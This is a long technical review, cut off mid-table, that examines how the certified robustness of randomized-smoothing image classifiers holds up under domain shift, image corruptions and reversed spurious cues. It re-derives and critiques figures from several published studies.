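Against pixel perturbations, the average certified radius (ACR) of the ResNet-50 was only about 6% smaller in the unseen domain than in the source domains. How good this is depends on how the researchers calculated the average, which is unclear. They write that they follow Zhai and colleagues in reporting the average radius "of correctly classified samples", but Zhai and colleagues use the standard ACR, which counts wrong predictions as zero.

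The two averages differ by a factor equal to the accuracy of the smoothed classifier g. An ordinary ResNet-50, trained on PACS without noise or attacks, is the best available guide to how that accuracy changes. It correctly classified 94.7% of clean source images and 80.2% of clean target images, a ratio of 0.85. If the accuracy of g fell in the same proportion, the two readings would have these consequences.

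| Quantity that fell by 6% | Change in mean radius among correct predictions | Change in ACR |
|---|---|---|
| Mean radius among correct predictions | −6% | −20% (0.94 × 0.85 = 0.80) |
| ACR, with wrong predictions as zero | +11% (0.94 / 0.85 = 1.11) | −6% |

The first row takes the researchers' wording literally. The placement of the averages beside the curves supports the second, since the area under such a curve is the standard ACR. The mean radius among correct predictions could also rise, however, because hard images with small radii may have dropped out of that average.

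On this estimate, ACR fell by between 6% and 20%. Even a 20% loss would leave four fifths of the average radius in place on a style of picture left out of the PACS training, which is a substantial result. But quoting the 6% alone, without saying what it is an average of, may leave out most of the loss.

### Why insensitivity to noise can carry over

Alhamoud and colleagues argue that a network trained on noisy images learns to be insensitive to noise, and that this insensitivity transfers to new domains. The idea is plausible because CERTIFY adds Gaussian noise from the same distribution to cartoons and photographs, even though they look different, and the network has already been trained to classify images in three styles despite that noise.

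To test the explanation, the researchers measured how often networks trained with and without noise classified noisy images correctly, at a noise level of 0.25. The table's first row gives the ordinary network's accuracy on clean images for comparison, and the last column is calculated from the other two.

| Training | Test images | Source accuracy | Target accuracy | Target / source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
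| Without noise | Clean | 94.7% | 80.2% | 0.85 |
| Without noise | Noisy | 60.3% | 52.7% | 0.87 |
| With noise | Noisy | 91.4% | 75.1% | 0.82 |

Noise training raised accuracy on noisy images by 31.1 percentage points in the source domains and by 22.4 points in the target domain. About 72% of the benefit therefore carried over to a style the network had not been trained on.

The noise-trained network still scored 16.3 points lower on noisy target images than on noisy source images, but most of this gap is the accuracy that any network loses in a new domain. If it had kept the same proportion of its accuracy as the ordinary network kept on clean images, it would have scored about 77.5% on the noisy target images, compared with its actual 75.1%. About 14 points of the gap therefore match the usual loss, and only about 2.4 are extra. Some of the extra loss could be chance, because the ordinary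 network's target accuracy varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 1.7 points.

These are the accuracies of the base classifier f, but they are closely connected to the certificates of g. The probability that f correctly classifies a random test image with random noise added equals the share of votes for the correct class, averaged over all test images. At σ = 0.25, this average share was therefore about 91.4% in the source domains and 75.1% in the target domain.

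An average vote does not determine an average radius. Two extreme cases show how much depends on the way the votes are spread:

- Every image gets either all the correct votes or none. The share of images with the maximum radius of 0.95 then falls from 91.4% to 75.1%. ACR falls by 18%, and the mean radius among correct predictions doesn't change at all.
- Every image gets exactly the average vote. All the predictions stay correct, but each radius falls from about 0.34 to 0.17, so both averages halve.

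The reported fall of 6% is much closer to the first case. It suggests that most target images either lost their correct label or kept it with nearly the same majority. We would expect this if the objects had become harder to recognize but the noise had not become harder to ignore.

The strongest form of the argument for transfer splits the problem into two parts. The part specific to smoothing is a stable vote under noise, and that stability seems to change little in a new domain. The other part is ordinary accuracy in new domains, which many researchers already work on. Alhamoud and colleagues expect progress there to improve certified robustness too, and a stronger network did have larger certified radii in the unseen domains. Still, when a certified label is wrong, knowing that the error has an ordinary cause doesn't help people who rely on the classifier.

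### Rotation, scaling and other deformations

Alhamoud and colleagues repeated the PACS experiment with DeformRS, a variant of randomized smoothing that two of them had published with others in 2022. It certifies predictions against changes such as rotation, which pixel certificates are unlikely to cover. DeformRS adds noise to the parameters of a transformation rather than to the pixel values. To certify against rotation, for example, it rotates the image by many random angles and takes a vote among the resulting predictions. The certified radius is an angle, and g's prediction provably stays the same for any rotation smaller than that angle.

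If the noise is Gaussian, the formula is the familiar one. If the random angles are spread evenly between −σ and σ, the radius is

R = σ(pA − pB).

The proof for a single setting starts by turning the original image by an angle t, which shifts the whole range of random angles by t. A fraction t/(2σ) of the range drops out at one end, and an equal, untested fraction enters at the other. In the worst case, the classifier chose the winning class A at all the lost angles and chooses its rival at all the new ones. A's share of the vote then falls from pA by t/(2σ) while the rival's rises from pB by the same amount, and the two are equal when t = σ(pA − pB). With random angles of up to 30 degrees either way and a vote of 90% to 10%, the prediction is guaranteed not to change under any rotation of less than 24 degrees.

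The researchers tested rotation, translation, scaling, affine transformations (which combine these and also allow slanting) and smooth warps built from cosine waves. Some certified robustness carried over to the unseen style for all five. More noise did not always help, because high noise levels for translation, affine transformations and warps could deform the pictures beyond recognition and reduce the average certified radius even on the styles used in training.

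### An unseen hospital

The second certification experiment is closer to a real use, and its result is less favourable. It uses Camelyon17, a collection of small images cut from microscope slides of tissue, and the classifier must decide whether each image contains a tumour. Slides from different hospitals look different. Alhamoud and colleagues trained the classifier on images from four hospitals and certified it on images from a fifth.

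At the new hospital, some of the certified robustness against pixel perturbations carried over, but certified accuracy dropped four times as much as it did on PACS. If the researchers are comparing this drop with their 6% figure, the loss was about 24%. This estimate is rough because the 6% refers to the average radius, not certified accuracy.

Lost accuracy is a less likely explanation here than on PACS. An ordinary network trained on the same four hospitals correctly classified 94% of the clean images from the fifth, so the change of hospital lowered its accuracy by at most 6 percentage points, compared with more than 14 for the change of style on PACS. Unless noise training makes a classifier much more sensitive to the change of hospital, most of the loss in certified accuracy must come from images that g still labels correctly, but with smaller majorities.

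Small drops in vote share alone can greatly reduce certified accuracy. At σ = 0.25, an image needs about 97.7% of the votes to have a certified radius of 0.5. If its share falls from 98% to 97%, the prediction is still correct and nearly unanimous, but the image no longer counts towards certified accuracy at that radius.

The hospital result therefore weakens the general explanation from PACS. Insensitivity to noise carried over well between styles as different as photographs and sketches, but apparently less well between sets of slides showing the same kind of tissue. One possible reason is that networks can recognize a drawn animal from its bold outline, while the signs of a tumour are in fine texture that noise hides more easily. The experiment doesn't test this, but it does show that a network can keep its accuracy in a new domain and still lose much of its certified robustness, so an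 engineer can't infer that robustness has carried over because accuracy has.

Alhamoud and colleagues call the larger drop concerning for two reasons. Privacy rules limit the sharing of medical data, so a hospital may have to use a classifier from elsewhere with little or no retraining. Medical images also contain noise from many sources, such as patients moving or breathing, the random arrival of X-rays and uneven magnetic fields in MRI scanners. These examples come from scanners, not microscope slides, and the certificates would cover only very faint noise of this sort. The weaker majorities are still concerning, because they mean that f misclassifies noisy slides from the new hospital more often.

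On these slides, the gap between the known hospitals and the new one was similar for translation, affine transformations and warps, but the certified radii against rotation hardly changed. The researchers attributed this to how the collection was made. Any tumour tissue that decides the label lies in a central square of 32 by 32 pixels, and a slide has no natural "up", so a rotated image looks much like the original. The rotation certificates thus carried over because slides from every hospital share this symmetry, and there is no reason to expect the same of pictures of houses or people.

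### How far the evidence reaches

Alhamoud and colleagues certified classifiers on only two collections. They used three others only for experiments with adversarial training, and the ordinary network's accuracy on clean images varied greatly among them.

| Collection | Source accuracy | Target accuracy | Target / source |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS | 84.3% | 74.6% | 0.88 |
| PACS | 94.7% | 80.2% | 0.85 |
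| OfficeHome | 77.1% | 58.9% | 0.76 |
| TerraIncognita | 86.7% | 44.1% | 0.51 |

If g lost as much accuracy as the ordinary network did on TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife pictures from automatic cameras at different sites, about half of its correct certificates would disappear even if every remaining majority stayed the same. PACS is one of the easier tests for keeping accuracy, and a result like the 6% would be surprising on TerraIncognita if wrong predictions counted as zero. The accuracy of adversarially trained networks under attack fell there from 53% to 4%, which is another reason for caution.

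One of the four held-out styles in PACS, photographs, was not strictly unseen, because the network had been pretrained on ImageNet's photographs. When photographs were held out, the average certified radius against translation was larger on the target than on the source. The average over the four splits includes this favourable case, and a network without such pretraining might lose more certified robustness.

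The certification results are also hard to compare precisely with those of other studies, because Alhamoud and colleagues plot certified accuracy as curves and state their two main findings as rounded comparisons, "around 6%" and "4 times". A table of certified accuracy at fixed radii for each noise level and each held-out style would show which average they used and whether the loss is concentrated at large radii, where small changes in the vote matter most.

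Between 2024 and 2026, nobody appears to have independently replicated either certification experiment. Alhamoud and colleagues released code with commands for the adversarial-training experiments, but for training and certifying the smoothed classifiers they refer readers to the separate DeformRS code. Later researchers have mostly studied related questions. *Certified Causal Defense with Generalizable Robustness* (2024) argues that most certified defences ignore other domains and can have markedly worse certified robustness there. *OODRobustBench*, a benchmark from the same year, covers 23 shifts in the kind of image, far more than the PACS study, but it measures robustness against attacks rather than certified robustness. Its results partly support both sides, since robustness fell severely under the shifts, but the models that were most robust on source images also tended to be the most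 robust on shifted ones.

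## The case that certified robustness is fragile: fog, blur and other image corruptions

The change of style in PACS cost a smoothed classifier somewhere between 6% and 20% of its average certified radius (ACR). Fog can cost it almost everything. Sun, Mehra and colleagues, in *A Spectral View of Randomized Smoothing under Common Corruptions* (2022), certified smoothed classifiers on test images degraded by fog, blur, noise and similar effects. On ImageNet, ACR fell by 57% on average and by 98% in fog. They conclude that these classifiers are not ready for use in the real world. (Sun, Mao and colleagues, who criticized ACR as a measure, are a different group.)

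### Fifteen corruptions in three groups

The test images come from CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C. These are the ordinary test images of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a set of small pictures in 100 classes) and ImageNet, each altered by one of 15 common corruptions at one of five severities. The corruptions change the quality of the picture but not the scene or its label, whereas the PACS test used new pictures in a new style.

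Sun, Mehra and colleagues sorted the corruptions by spatial frequency. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, and the frequency of a pattern is the number of times it repeats across the picture. Low frequencies make up broad shading and large shapes, and high frequencies make up fine detail. A Fourier transform calculates the strength of each wave (its amplitude) and the position of its crests (its phase). By comparing average amplitudes, the researchers arrived at three rough groups:

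- high frequency: Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise, pixelation and JPEG compression
- middle frequency: defocus, glass, motion and zoom blur, and elastic distortion
- low frequency: brightness, contrast, fog, frost and snow

They trained a ResNet-110 for the CIFAR datasets at σ = 0.25 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet at σ = 0.5. For each corruption and severity, they ran the usual certification on 500 CIFAR images or 350 ImageNet images. The table gives the standard ACR for plain Gaussian augmentation, with percentage changes from the clean images.

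| Test images | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.461 | 0.238 | 0.600 |
| High-frequency corruptions | 0.435 (−6%) | 0.208 (−13%) | 0.385 (−36%) |
| Middle-frequency corruptions | 0.353 (−23%) | 0.167 (−30%) | 0.228 (−62%) |
| Low-frequency corruptions | 0.301 (−35%) | 0.131 (−45%) | 0.155 (−74%) |
| All 15 corruptions | 0.363 (−21%) | 0.169 (−29%) | 0.256 (−57%) |

The middle-frequency figure for CIFAR-100 is the average of the five individual results. The published summary gives 0.182, which does not match them.

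SmoothAdv and MACER had a higher ACR than Gaussian augmentation on clean CIFAR-10 images (0.519 and 0.539), but all three methods lost the same proportion of it, 21%, on the corrupted images. At the highest severity, some losses on CIFAR-10 reached 54%.

The paper does not report the accuracy of the smoothed classifier g, so readers cannot tell how much of the loss comes from wrong predictions and how much from smaller radii.

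### Why training with noise protects some frequencies

Sun, Mehra and colleagues attribute this pattern to the noise used in training. The power of natural images falls roughly with the square of the frequency, so a component that repeats ten times across a picture typically has about a hundredth of the power of one that repeats once. Gaussian noise has the same power at every frequency, so it is weak relative to the image at low frequencies and overwhelms it at high ones. Training on noisy images therefore mainly makes a network insensitive to high-frequency changes.

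To check this without relying on a particular set of corruptions, they ran a Fourier sensitivity test. They built an image containing a wave of a single frequency and scaled it to an l2 norm of 4. They added it to or subtracted it from each of 200 CIFAR-10 test images, treating the three colour channels separately, and computed the ACR on the results. They repeated this for the other frequencies and plotted each ACR as a point on a heat map, with the lowest frequencies at the centre and the highest at the edges.

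The heat maps for Gaussian augmentation, SmoothAdv and MACER look alike. ACR is high near the edges and stays below 0.3 at all low and middle frequencies. These maps are the best evidence for the frequency explanation, because the perturbation has the same l2 size at every frequency, while fog and JPEG compression may alter an image by very different amounts.

At σ = 0.25, the training noise typically moves an image by about 0.25 along any single wave. A change of 4 is 16 times as large, so training did not prepare the network for changes of this size at any frequency. High-frequency changes probably do less harm because noise buries the fine detail of an image so thoroughly that the network learns to ignore high frequencies altogether. Even a strong false pattern there then has little effect. The network has to rely on low frequencies instead, so a false pattern in that range causes errors.

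Research on uncertified networks supports the same conclusion. *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2022) describes a trade-off in which robustness to Gaussian noise improves but performance in fog drops markedly. *HybridAugment++* (2023) describes a similar trade-off for training on high-frequency changes in general, which reduces either robustness to low-frequency corruptions or clean accuracy. According to *How Does Frequency Bias Affect the Robustness of Neural Image Classifiers* (2022), data augmentation can make networks rely too much on low-frequency features, which makes them less robust to corruptions that affect those features. Sun, Mehra and colleagues regard a theoretical explanation of the gap between high and low frequencies as an open problem.

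### FourierMix, and what it adds

If noise training neglects low frequencies, a natural remedy is to vary the training images at every frequency, in proportion to how much content they have at that frequency. Sun, Mehra and colleagues propose FourierMix, which does this in five steps.

1. Apply a Fourier transform to a training image to get the amplitude and phase at each frequency.
2. Multiply each amplitude by its own random factor, which lies between 0.8 and 1.2 at the mildest setting and between 0.4 and 1.6 at the strongest.
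3. Add a random angle to each phase. For CIFAR images, the limit is 15 degrees at the mildest setting and 45 at the strongest, because phase carries most of what makes an object recognizable. The larger ImageNet pictures tolerate 45 to 135 degrees.
4. Transform the result back into an image and blend it with a copy of the original that has undergone a random affine transformation, such as a rotation or a shift.
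5. Combine several such blends with random weights, then mix the combination with the original image.

This method differs from adding noise because it multiplies the amplitudes, so a factor of 1.2 changes a strong low-frequency wave by the same proportion as a weak high-frequency one. Training also includes the usual Gaussian noise.

The second part of the remedy is a penalty called hierarchical consistency regularization (HCR). For each training image, the program takes the original and two FourierMix versions and makes two noisy copies of each. The penalty rises when f's predictions differ between noisy copies of the same version, and when the average predictions differ between the three versions. Without the FourierMix versions, HCR reduces to the consistency regularization of Jeong and Shin.

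The full method raised ACR from 0.363 to 0.460 on CIFAR-10-C and from 0.256 to 0.397 on ImageNet-C. Consistency regularization alone, without FourierMix, achieved most of that gain. The table also includes AugMix, an older augmentation method that similarly mixes altered copies of an image but does not change amplitudes and phases.

| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10-C, all | CIFAR-10-C, low | ImageNet clean | ImageNet-C, all | ImageNet-C, low |
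|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.461 | 0.363 | 0.301 | 0.600 | 0.256 | 0.155 |
| Gaussian noise + consistency | 0.535 | 0.439 | 0.346 | 0.736 | 0.395 | 0.220 |
| FourierMix without consistency | 0.455 | 0.388 | 0.326 | – | – | – |
| AugMix + HCR | 0.520 | 0.437 | 0.369 | 0.727 | 0.390 | 0.234 |
| FourierMix + HCR | 0.535 | 0.460 | 0.384 | 0.750 | 0.397 | 0.239 |

On CIFAR-10-C, consistency training alone provides 0.076 of the 0.097 total gain. On ImageNet-C it provides 0.139 of 0.141, so FourierMix adds almost nothing to the average there. FourierMix helps more on low-frequency corruptions, where it accounts for nearly half of the gain on CIFAR-10 and about a quarter on ImageNet. On ImageNet's high-frequency corruptions, it does slightly worse than consistency training alone (0.567 against 0.581).

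The ImageNet baseline is also weak. Its clean ACR of 0.600 is well below the 0.720 of Cohen and colleagues' classifier, which has the same noise level and type of network. This may be because Sun, Mehra and colleagues left out the input normalization layer, which they found harmed certification on corrupted images. A gain of more than 50% over this baseline is therefore weak evidence for FourierMix.

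In *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness*, Jeong, Kim and Shin (2022) give another reason to think that consistent predictions under noise improve robustness to corruptions. Their method changes only how training uses noisy copies of each image. If f often misclassifies an image under noise, the method trains only on the easiest copies. If f classifies all the copies correctly, the method searches for harder noise and penalizes predictions that change. Although the method has no augmentation aimed at fog or blur, they report significantly better robustness to common corruptions than with other training methods for smoothed classifiers.

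FourierMix does better on some corruptions outside the usual 15. The supplement to *A Spectral View of Randomized Smoothing under Common Corruptions* reports results on ImageNet-C̄, a collection of ten other corruptions. FourierMix with HCR raised the mean ACR there to 0.411, from 0.395 with consistency alone. The whole improvement came from brown noise, where ACR rose from 0.395 to 0.535, and plasma noise, where it rose from 0.113 to 0.215. Both add irregular patterns with most of their power at low frequencies, and FourierMix should help with such changes if the frequency explanation is right.

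Existing collections cover the frequencies unevenly, so Sun, Mehra and colleagues also built their own, CIFAR-10-F and CIFAR-100-F. Each test set adds noise centred on one of 16 frequencies, with four settings for its spread to neighbouring frequencies and three l2 sizes (8, 10 and 12), making 192 in total. The noise is stronger at frequencies where the clean image has more power. ACR dipped at middle frequencies when the noise was narrowly concentrated. FourierMix with HCR beat AugMix with HCR by an average of 11.8% on CIFAR-10-F and 16.0% on CIFAR-100-F. These are the clearest gains for the Fourier step, although the researchers designed both the method and the test sets around the frequency spectrum.

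They also tried adapting a trained network to each corruption. To keep the certificates valid, they adapted it once on 500 corrupted images and then froze it. Recomputing the statistics of the batch normalization layers gave an ACR of 0.356 on CIFAR-10-C, and TENT, which also adjusts those layers to make predictions more confident, gave 0.357. The unadapted network did slightly better, at 0.363. The researchers think 500 images were too few to correct the shift.

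### Is the method at fault, or are the images harder?

Sun, Mehra and colleagues argue that the losses reveal "a methodological shortcoming" and that low-frequency corruptions are not simply too difficult. Their evidence is that leading uncertified networks remain accurate in all three groups and at every severity. This shows that the objects are still recognizable, but the comparison is unequal. Some of the uncertified networks were trained specifically to withstand corruptions, and they classify a foggy picture without added noise, while a smoothed classifier has to recognize it under heavy noise.

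Results for the individual low-frequency corruptions suggest that this difference matters.

| Corruption | CIFAR-10, Gaussian | CIFAR-10, FourierMix + HCR | ImageNet, Gaussian | ImageNet, FourierMix + HCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.461 | 0.535 | 0.600 | 0.750 |
| Brightness | 0.439 | 0.517 | 0.419 | 0.544 |
| Snow | 0.394 | 0.477 | 0.148 | 0.249 |
| Frost | 0.347 | 0.432 | 0.170 | 0.295 |
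| Fog | 0.187 | 0.275 | 0.013 | 0.039 |
| Contrast | 0.137 | 0.220 | 0.027 | 0.069 |

Fog and reduced contrast do far more damage than the other corruptions. Without them, the low-frequency average for Gaussian training on CIFAR-10 would be 0.393, which is higher than the middle-frequency average of 0.353. On ImageNet, it would be 0.246, compared with a middle-frequency average of 0.228. Brightness is also a low-frequency change, but it reduces ACR on CIFAR-10 by only 5%.

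Fog and low contrast both make an image fainter, and a short calculation shows why this reduces certified radii whatever the training. Suppose fading pulls every pixel value towards a grey level m, so that a share s of the contrast remains:

x′ = m + s(x − m).

Now suppose a network knows exactly how the image has faded and restores the contrast before classifying it. Given a noisy copy x′ + ε, it recovers

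m + (x′ + ε − m)/s = x + ε/s.

The original image is restored, but the noise is now 1/s times as strong. The vote on the faded image at noise level σ is therefore the same as the vote on the original image at noise level σ/s. The radius is still σΦ⁻¹(pA), so it is s times the radius the original image would have at noise level σ/s.

Halving the contrast at σ = 0.25 would give half the ACR for clean images at σ = 0.5. Sun, Mao and colleagues report an ACR of 0.562 for Gaussian training on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, so the result would be about 0.28. That is 39% below the full-contrast ACR of 0.461 at σ = 0.25, even for a network that handles the fading perfectly. With a fifth of the contrast left, the noise would be equivalent to a σ of 1.25 on the original image, which is more than the whole range from black to white.

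Part of the loss therefore comes from measuring robustness in absolute pixel distance. Fading brings images of different classes closer together, so a smaller perturbation can turn one into another, and the correct certified radius is smaller. No augmentation can remove this part of the loss, which would explain why FourierMix helped with brown and plasma noise on ImageNet but left fog with an ACR of only 0.039.

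The supplement to *A Spectral View of Randomized Smoothing under Common Corruptions* also reports a test of CROWN-IBP, a method that uses no Gaussian noise. It certifies a network by calculating, layer by layer, how far its outputs can move when the input changes. On a ResNet-18, its certified accuracy at radius 0.25 fell from 39.1% on clean CIFAR-10 images to 24.9% on low-frequency corruptions, a relative loss of 36%. With randomized smoothing, the same type of network fell from 65.0% to 42.8%, a relative loss of 34%. Sun, Mehra and colleagues present this as evidence that the weakness is general. It also suggests that the frequency spectrum of the noise isn't the only cause, since a method without noise lost a similar share of its certified accuracy.

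Training accounts for some of the loss. On CIFAR-10, models kept 65% of their clean ACR on low-frequency corruptions when trained with Gaussian noise, 65% when consistency training was added, and 72% with FourierMix and HCR. Lost contrast also can't explain the results of the Fourier sensitivity test, because adding a wave leaves the original contrast in place. The evidence that the method is at fault is therefore strong for added low-frequency patterns but much weaker for fog and low contrast, which produced the most dramatic results. A fairer test of the claim would train a network on noisy, foggy images and then certify it in fog, to measure how much certified robustness is achievable there.

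All the smoothed classifiers in these experiments were trained directly on noisy images. Denoised smoothing may have a different frequency bias because it can use a classifier trained without added noise. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) does not settle this, because the shift it studies is the difference between real images and the denoiser's imperfect output, not fog or blur.

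### Certifying against the corruption itself

A pixel certificate for a foggy picture does not cover the change from clear weather to fog. Some researchers have tried to certify that change instead.

Fog can't be written as a simple formula, so *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning* (Wong and Kolter, 2020) trains a neural network to generate corruptions. This generator learns from pairs of clean and corrupted CIFAR-10 images, using 12 of the 15 common corruptions at the highest severity and leaving out the three kinds of noise. It takes a clean image and a list of numbers, called a code, and produces a corrupted version of the image. Codes near the centre of the code space give mild changes, and distant ones give severe changes. The learned perturbation set is all the images the generator can make from codes within a chosen distance of the centre.

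Randomized smoothing then adds noise to the codes, much as DeformRS adds noise to the angle of a rotation. The program generates a corrupted image from each noisy code, f classifies each image, and the smoothed classifier returns the most common class. The certified radius is a distance in the code space.

A quarter of the corrupted images had codes within 2.7 of the centre, half within 3.9 and three quarters within 10.2. With a noise level of 1.22 in the code space, g correctly classified 94.0% of clean images and 92.6% of corrupted ones. Its certified accuracy was 66.1% at a radius of 2.7 and 15.3% at 3.9. Raising the noise level to 3.19 increased certified accuracy at 3.9 to 39.4%, but no image had a certified radius of 10.2. Wong and Kolter suggest that noise strong enough to certify that radius pushes the codes towards the edge of what the generator has learned.

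Each corruption occupies its own range of distances. A radius of 5 includes all the defocus blur, motion blur and JPEG compression, but leaves out fog, frost, snow, glass blur and elastic distortion. The useful certificates therefore cover some of the milder corruptions but none of the weather-related ones. They apply to the generator's imitations, which are close to the real corruptions but not identical. The generator also needs the clean picture to produce the corrupted copies, but a camera in fog captures only the foggy picture.

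Later methods deal with that last difficulty by using corruptions that combine simply. For example, brightening an image twice is the same as brightening it once by a larger amount, so applying more of the corruption to an already altered image still allows conclusions about the original. *TSS* (2021) calls such changes resolvable and designs a separate smoothing procedure for each type. It also covers changes such as rotation, which are not exactly resolvable because rotating an image requires interpolating pixel values.

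*GSmooth* (Hao, Ying and colleagues, 2022) extends the approach to corruptions without a usable formula. It trains a network to imitate the corruption, then adds noise to both the corruption's strength and an internal layer of the network. The noise in the internal layer makes the combined change resolvable, and the method reduces the certified radius to allow for imperfect imitation. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 45.3% for pixelation, 44.6% for zoom blur and 25.0% for defocus blur, each up to a chosen strength. The main results do not include weather corruptions.

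For brightness and contrast, the certified accuracy was 82.5%, even though reduced contrast was the worst corruption for pixel certificates on CIFAR-10. The two results are compatible because Hao and colleagues varied brightness and contrast directly, without adding pixel noise, so a faded object could remain easy to recognize.

Guarantees against several corruptions at once are harder to obtain, though real weather often combines them. *General Lipschitz* (2023) reports correct predictions with a guarantee against a range of Gaussian blur for 59% of ImageNet test images. The figure was 20% for a combination of blur, a shift of up to three pixels in each direction, a brightness change of up to 0.1 and a contrast change of up to 5%.

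In *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*, Yuan, Wang and Su (2023) represent weather filters, style changes and the opening and closing of eyes as directions in the latent space of a generative model. They certify the classifier along those directions without randomized smoothing. The certificate covers only the images that the generative model produces along the chosen direction, so an engineer still has to decide in advance which kinds of weather to include and check that the model depicts them faithfully.

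## When a misleading cue reverses: large radii around wrong answers

Certified robustness can collapse even when every image is clear, if the classifier relies on a cue that indicates the right class in the source domain and the wrong one in the target domain. Qiao, Yin, Chen and Ma (*Certified Causal Defense with Generalizable Robustness*, AAAI 2025) argue that this loss stems from spurious correlations that classifiers learn, which are links between a feature and the label that hold in the source domain but can vanish or reverse elsewhere.

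Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) give a simple example in *Invariant Risk Minimization*. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a network can do well in training just by telling green from beige. Such a network then misclassifies a cow standing on a beach.

### Coloured MNIST

Qiao and colleagues demonstrate the problem on coloured MNIST. Arjovsky and colleagues derived this dataset from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, in three steps.

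1. Give the digits 0 to 4 one label and the digits 5 to 9 the other, which makes a two-class task.
2. Flip the label of a quarter of the images at random. Even a classifier that reads every digit correctly can then be right only 75% of the time.
3. Colour each digit red or green. The colour agrees with the final label for 80% of the images in one training domain, 90% in the other and only 10% in the target domain.

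Colour predicts the label correctly for 85% of the training images on average and shape for only 75%, so a network that minimizes its training error relies mainly on colour. Arjovsky and colleagues found that an ordinary network classified 87.4% of the training images correctly but only 17.1% of the target images. A network given only grey digits classified 73.0% of the target images correctly.

Smoothing does not help when a misleading cue reverses. For Gaussian augmentation at σ = 0.25, Qiao and colleagues report 21% accuracy and an average certified radius (ACR) of 0.07 on coloured MNIST, compared with 72% and 0.37 on MNIST without the colours. Networks normally classify MNIST digits almost perfectly, so the 72% suggests that a quarter of the labels were also wrong in the version without colours, and that the classifier came close to the highest accuracy possible.

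On these figures, the mean radius among correct predictions (ACR divided by accuracy) fell from 0.51 to 0.33. However, for the same method, dataset and noise level, the appendix gives an accuracy of 11.7% and an ACR of 0.0744, which implies a mean radius of 0.64, larger than on plain MNIST. The 21% may be the accuracy of the base classifier or come from a different training run. The appendix figures are probably more reliable, because the appendix lists the accuracy of g beside its ACR. If so, the radii did not shrink, and the whole loss in ACR comes from wrong predictions.

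### Why the radii stay large

The training data for coloured MNIST includes red and green versions of both classes, and only their proportions change in the target domain. For a given image, g has the same vote and the same radius in both domains. ACR falls because the images g gets wrong are much more common in the target domain.

Suppose g follows colour alone and its vote is unanimous on every image. At σ = 0.25, CERTIFY would then return its maximum radius, 0.95, for every image, with the following results:

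| | Source domains | Target domain |
|---|---|---|
| Certified accuracy at every radius up to 0.95 | 85% | 10% |
| ACR | 0.81 | 0.095 |
| Certified ratio (right or wrong) | 100% | 100% |

A real classifier comes very close to this. Qiao and colleagues report that a classifier trained with consistency regularization has a certified accuracy on the target images of 10.7% at radius 0 and 10.1% at radius 0.9, with an ACR of 0.0997.

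Neither check available before deployment would reveal the problem. A classifier that ignored colour could not exceed 75% on source images, so an engineer comparing certified accuracy there would prefer the one that follows colour. Unlabelled target images would not help, because the certified ratio stays the same.

The large radii are correct, since colour is hard to change with a small perturbation. To turn a red digit green, an attacker has to reduce the red channel to zero and raise the green channel to its maximum. If the digit has 100 fully bright pixels, that changes 200 values by the full range of 1, an l2 distance of √200, or about 14. Even going halfway requires a distance of about 7. A network that relies on colour can therefore be very robust to pixel perturbations and still be wrong on nine target images out of ten.

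### The same test on faces and drawings

Qiao and colleagues built two more tests in the same way. In their version of CelebA, which contains photographs of celebrities, the task is to tell whether a person is smiling, and the misleading cue is blond hair. In their version of DomainNet, which contains pictures in six styles, the task is to tell animals from vehicles, and the cue is whether the picture is clip art or a sketch. As on coloured MNIST, the cue matches the correct class for 90% of images in one training domain, 80% in the other and 10% in the target domain.

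Alhamoud and colleagues held out a whole style in their PACS experiment. This DomainNet experiment instead trains the network on both styles and changes only the link between style and label. The dataset is also small, with 2,000 training images and 200 target images.

The table gives certified accuracy and ACR on the target images at σ = 0.12. GLEAN, the method Qiao and colleagues propose, is meant to make the network ignore the cue.

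| Training | Coloured MNIST: r = 0 / r = 0.45 | ACR | CelebA: r = 0 / r = 0.45 | ACR | DomainNet: r = 0 / r = 0.45 | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 18.1% / 6.0% | 0.046 | 31% / 17% | 0.122 | 33% / 19% | 0.122 |
| MACER | 23.6% / 1.9% | 0.048 | 21% / 6% | 0.053 | 28% / 27% | 0.127 |
| SmoothAdv | 27.2% / 1.3% | 0.052 | 25% / 5% | 0.062 | 27% / 18% | 0.110 |
| Consistency | 12.1% / 10.3% | 0.049 | 24% / 20% | 0.099 | 27% / 27% | 0.123 |
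| GLEAN | 64.3% / 38.6% | 0.247 | 62% / 38% | 0.233 | 63% / 23% | 0.209 |

Every method except GLEAN does worse than a coin toss on all three sets. Methods that enlarge certified radii give no reliable protection. Compared with plain Gaussian augmentation, MACER and SmoothAdv are more accurate on coloured MNIST but less accurate on CelebA, and consistency regularization is less accurate on all three sets.

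The DomainNet result for consistency regularization is the clearest example of large radii alongside wrong answers. Its certified accuracy is 27% at every radius listed from 0 to 0.45, and its ACR, to four decimal places, is 0.1234. With 100,000 noisy copies at σ = 0.12, the largest radius that can be certified is 0.457, and

0.27 × 0.457 = 0.1234.

Almost every correct prediction has the largest radius the procedure can give, although g fails on 73% of the images. An average radius over correct predictions alone would therefore be close to the maximum and would not reflect those failures. The study does not report radii for the failures. In a two-class task, CERTIFY abstains only when the vote is almost even, so most failures are probably wrong predictions that also have large majorities.

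The flat curve also shows why a curve's height matters more than its shape. Consistency regularization rewards agreement between noisy copies of an image, whichever feature produces that agreement. If the feature is drawing style, the votes become unanimous but the classifier gets no better at recognizing animals. Qiao and colleagues describe baselines with flat, low curves as "somewhat meaningless".

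### A constant answer would score about as well

The same reasoning raises a problem for GLEAN's results. Each of the three target sets contains equal numbers of the two classes, so a program that gives every image the same answer would have a certified accuracy of 50% at every radius up to the limit and an ACR of half the limit.

| Noise level | Constant answer | GLEAN, coloured MNIST | GLEAN, CelebA | GLEAN, DomainNet |
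|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.12 | 0.229 | 0.247 | 0.233 | 0.209 |
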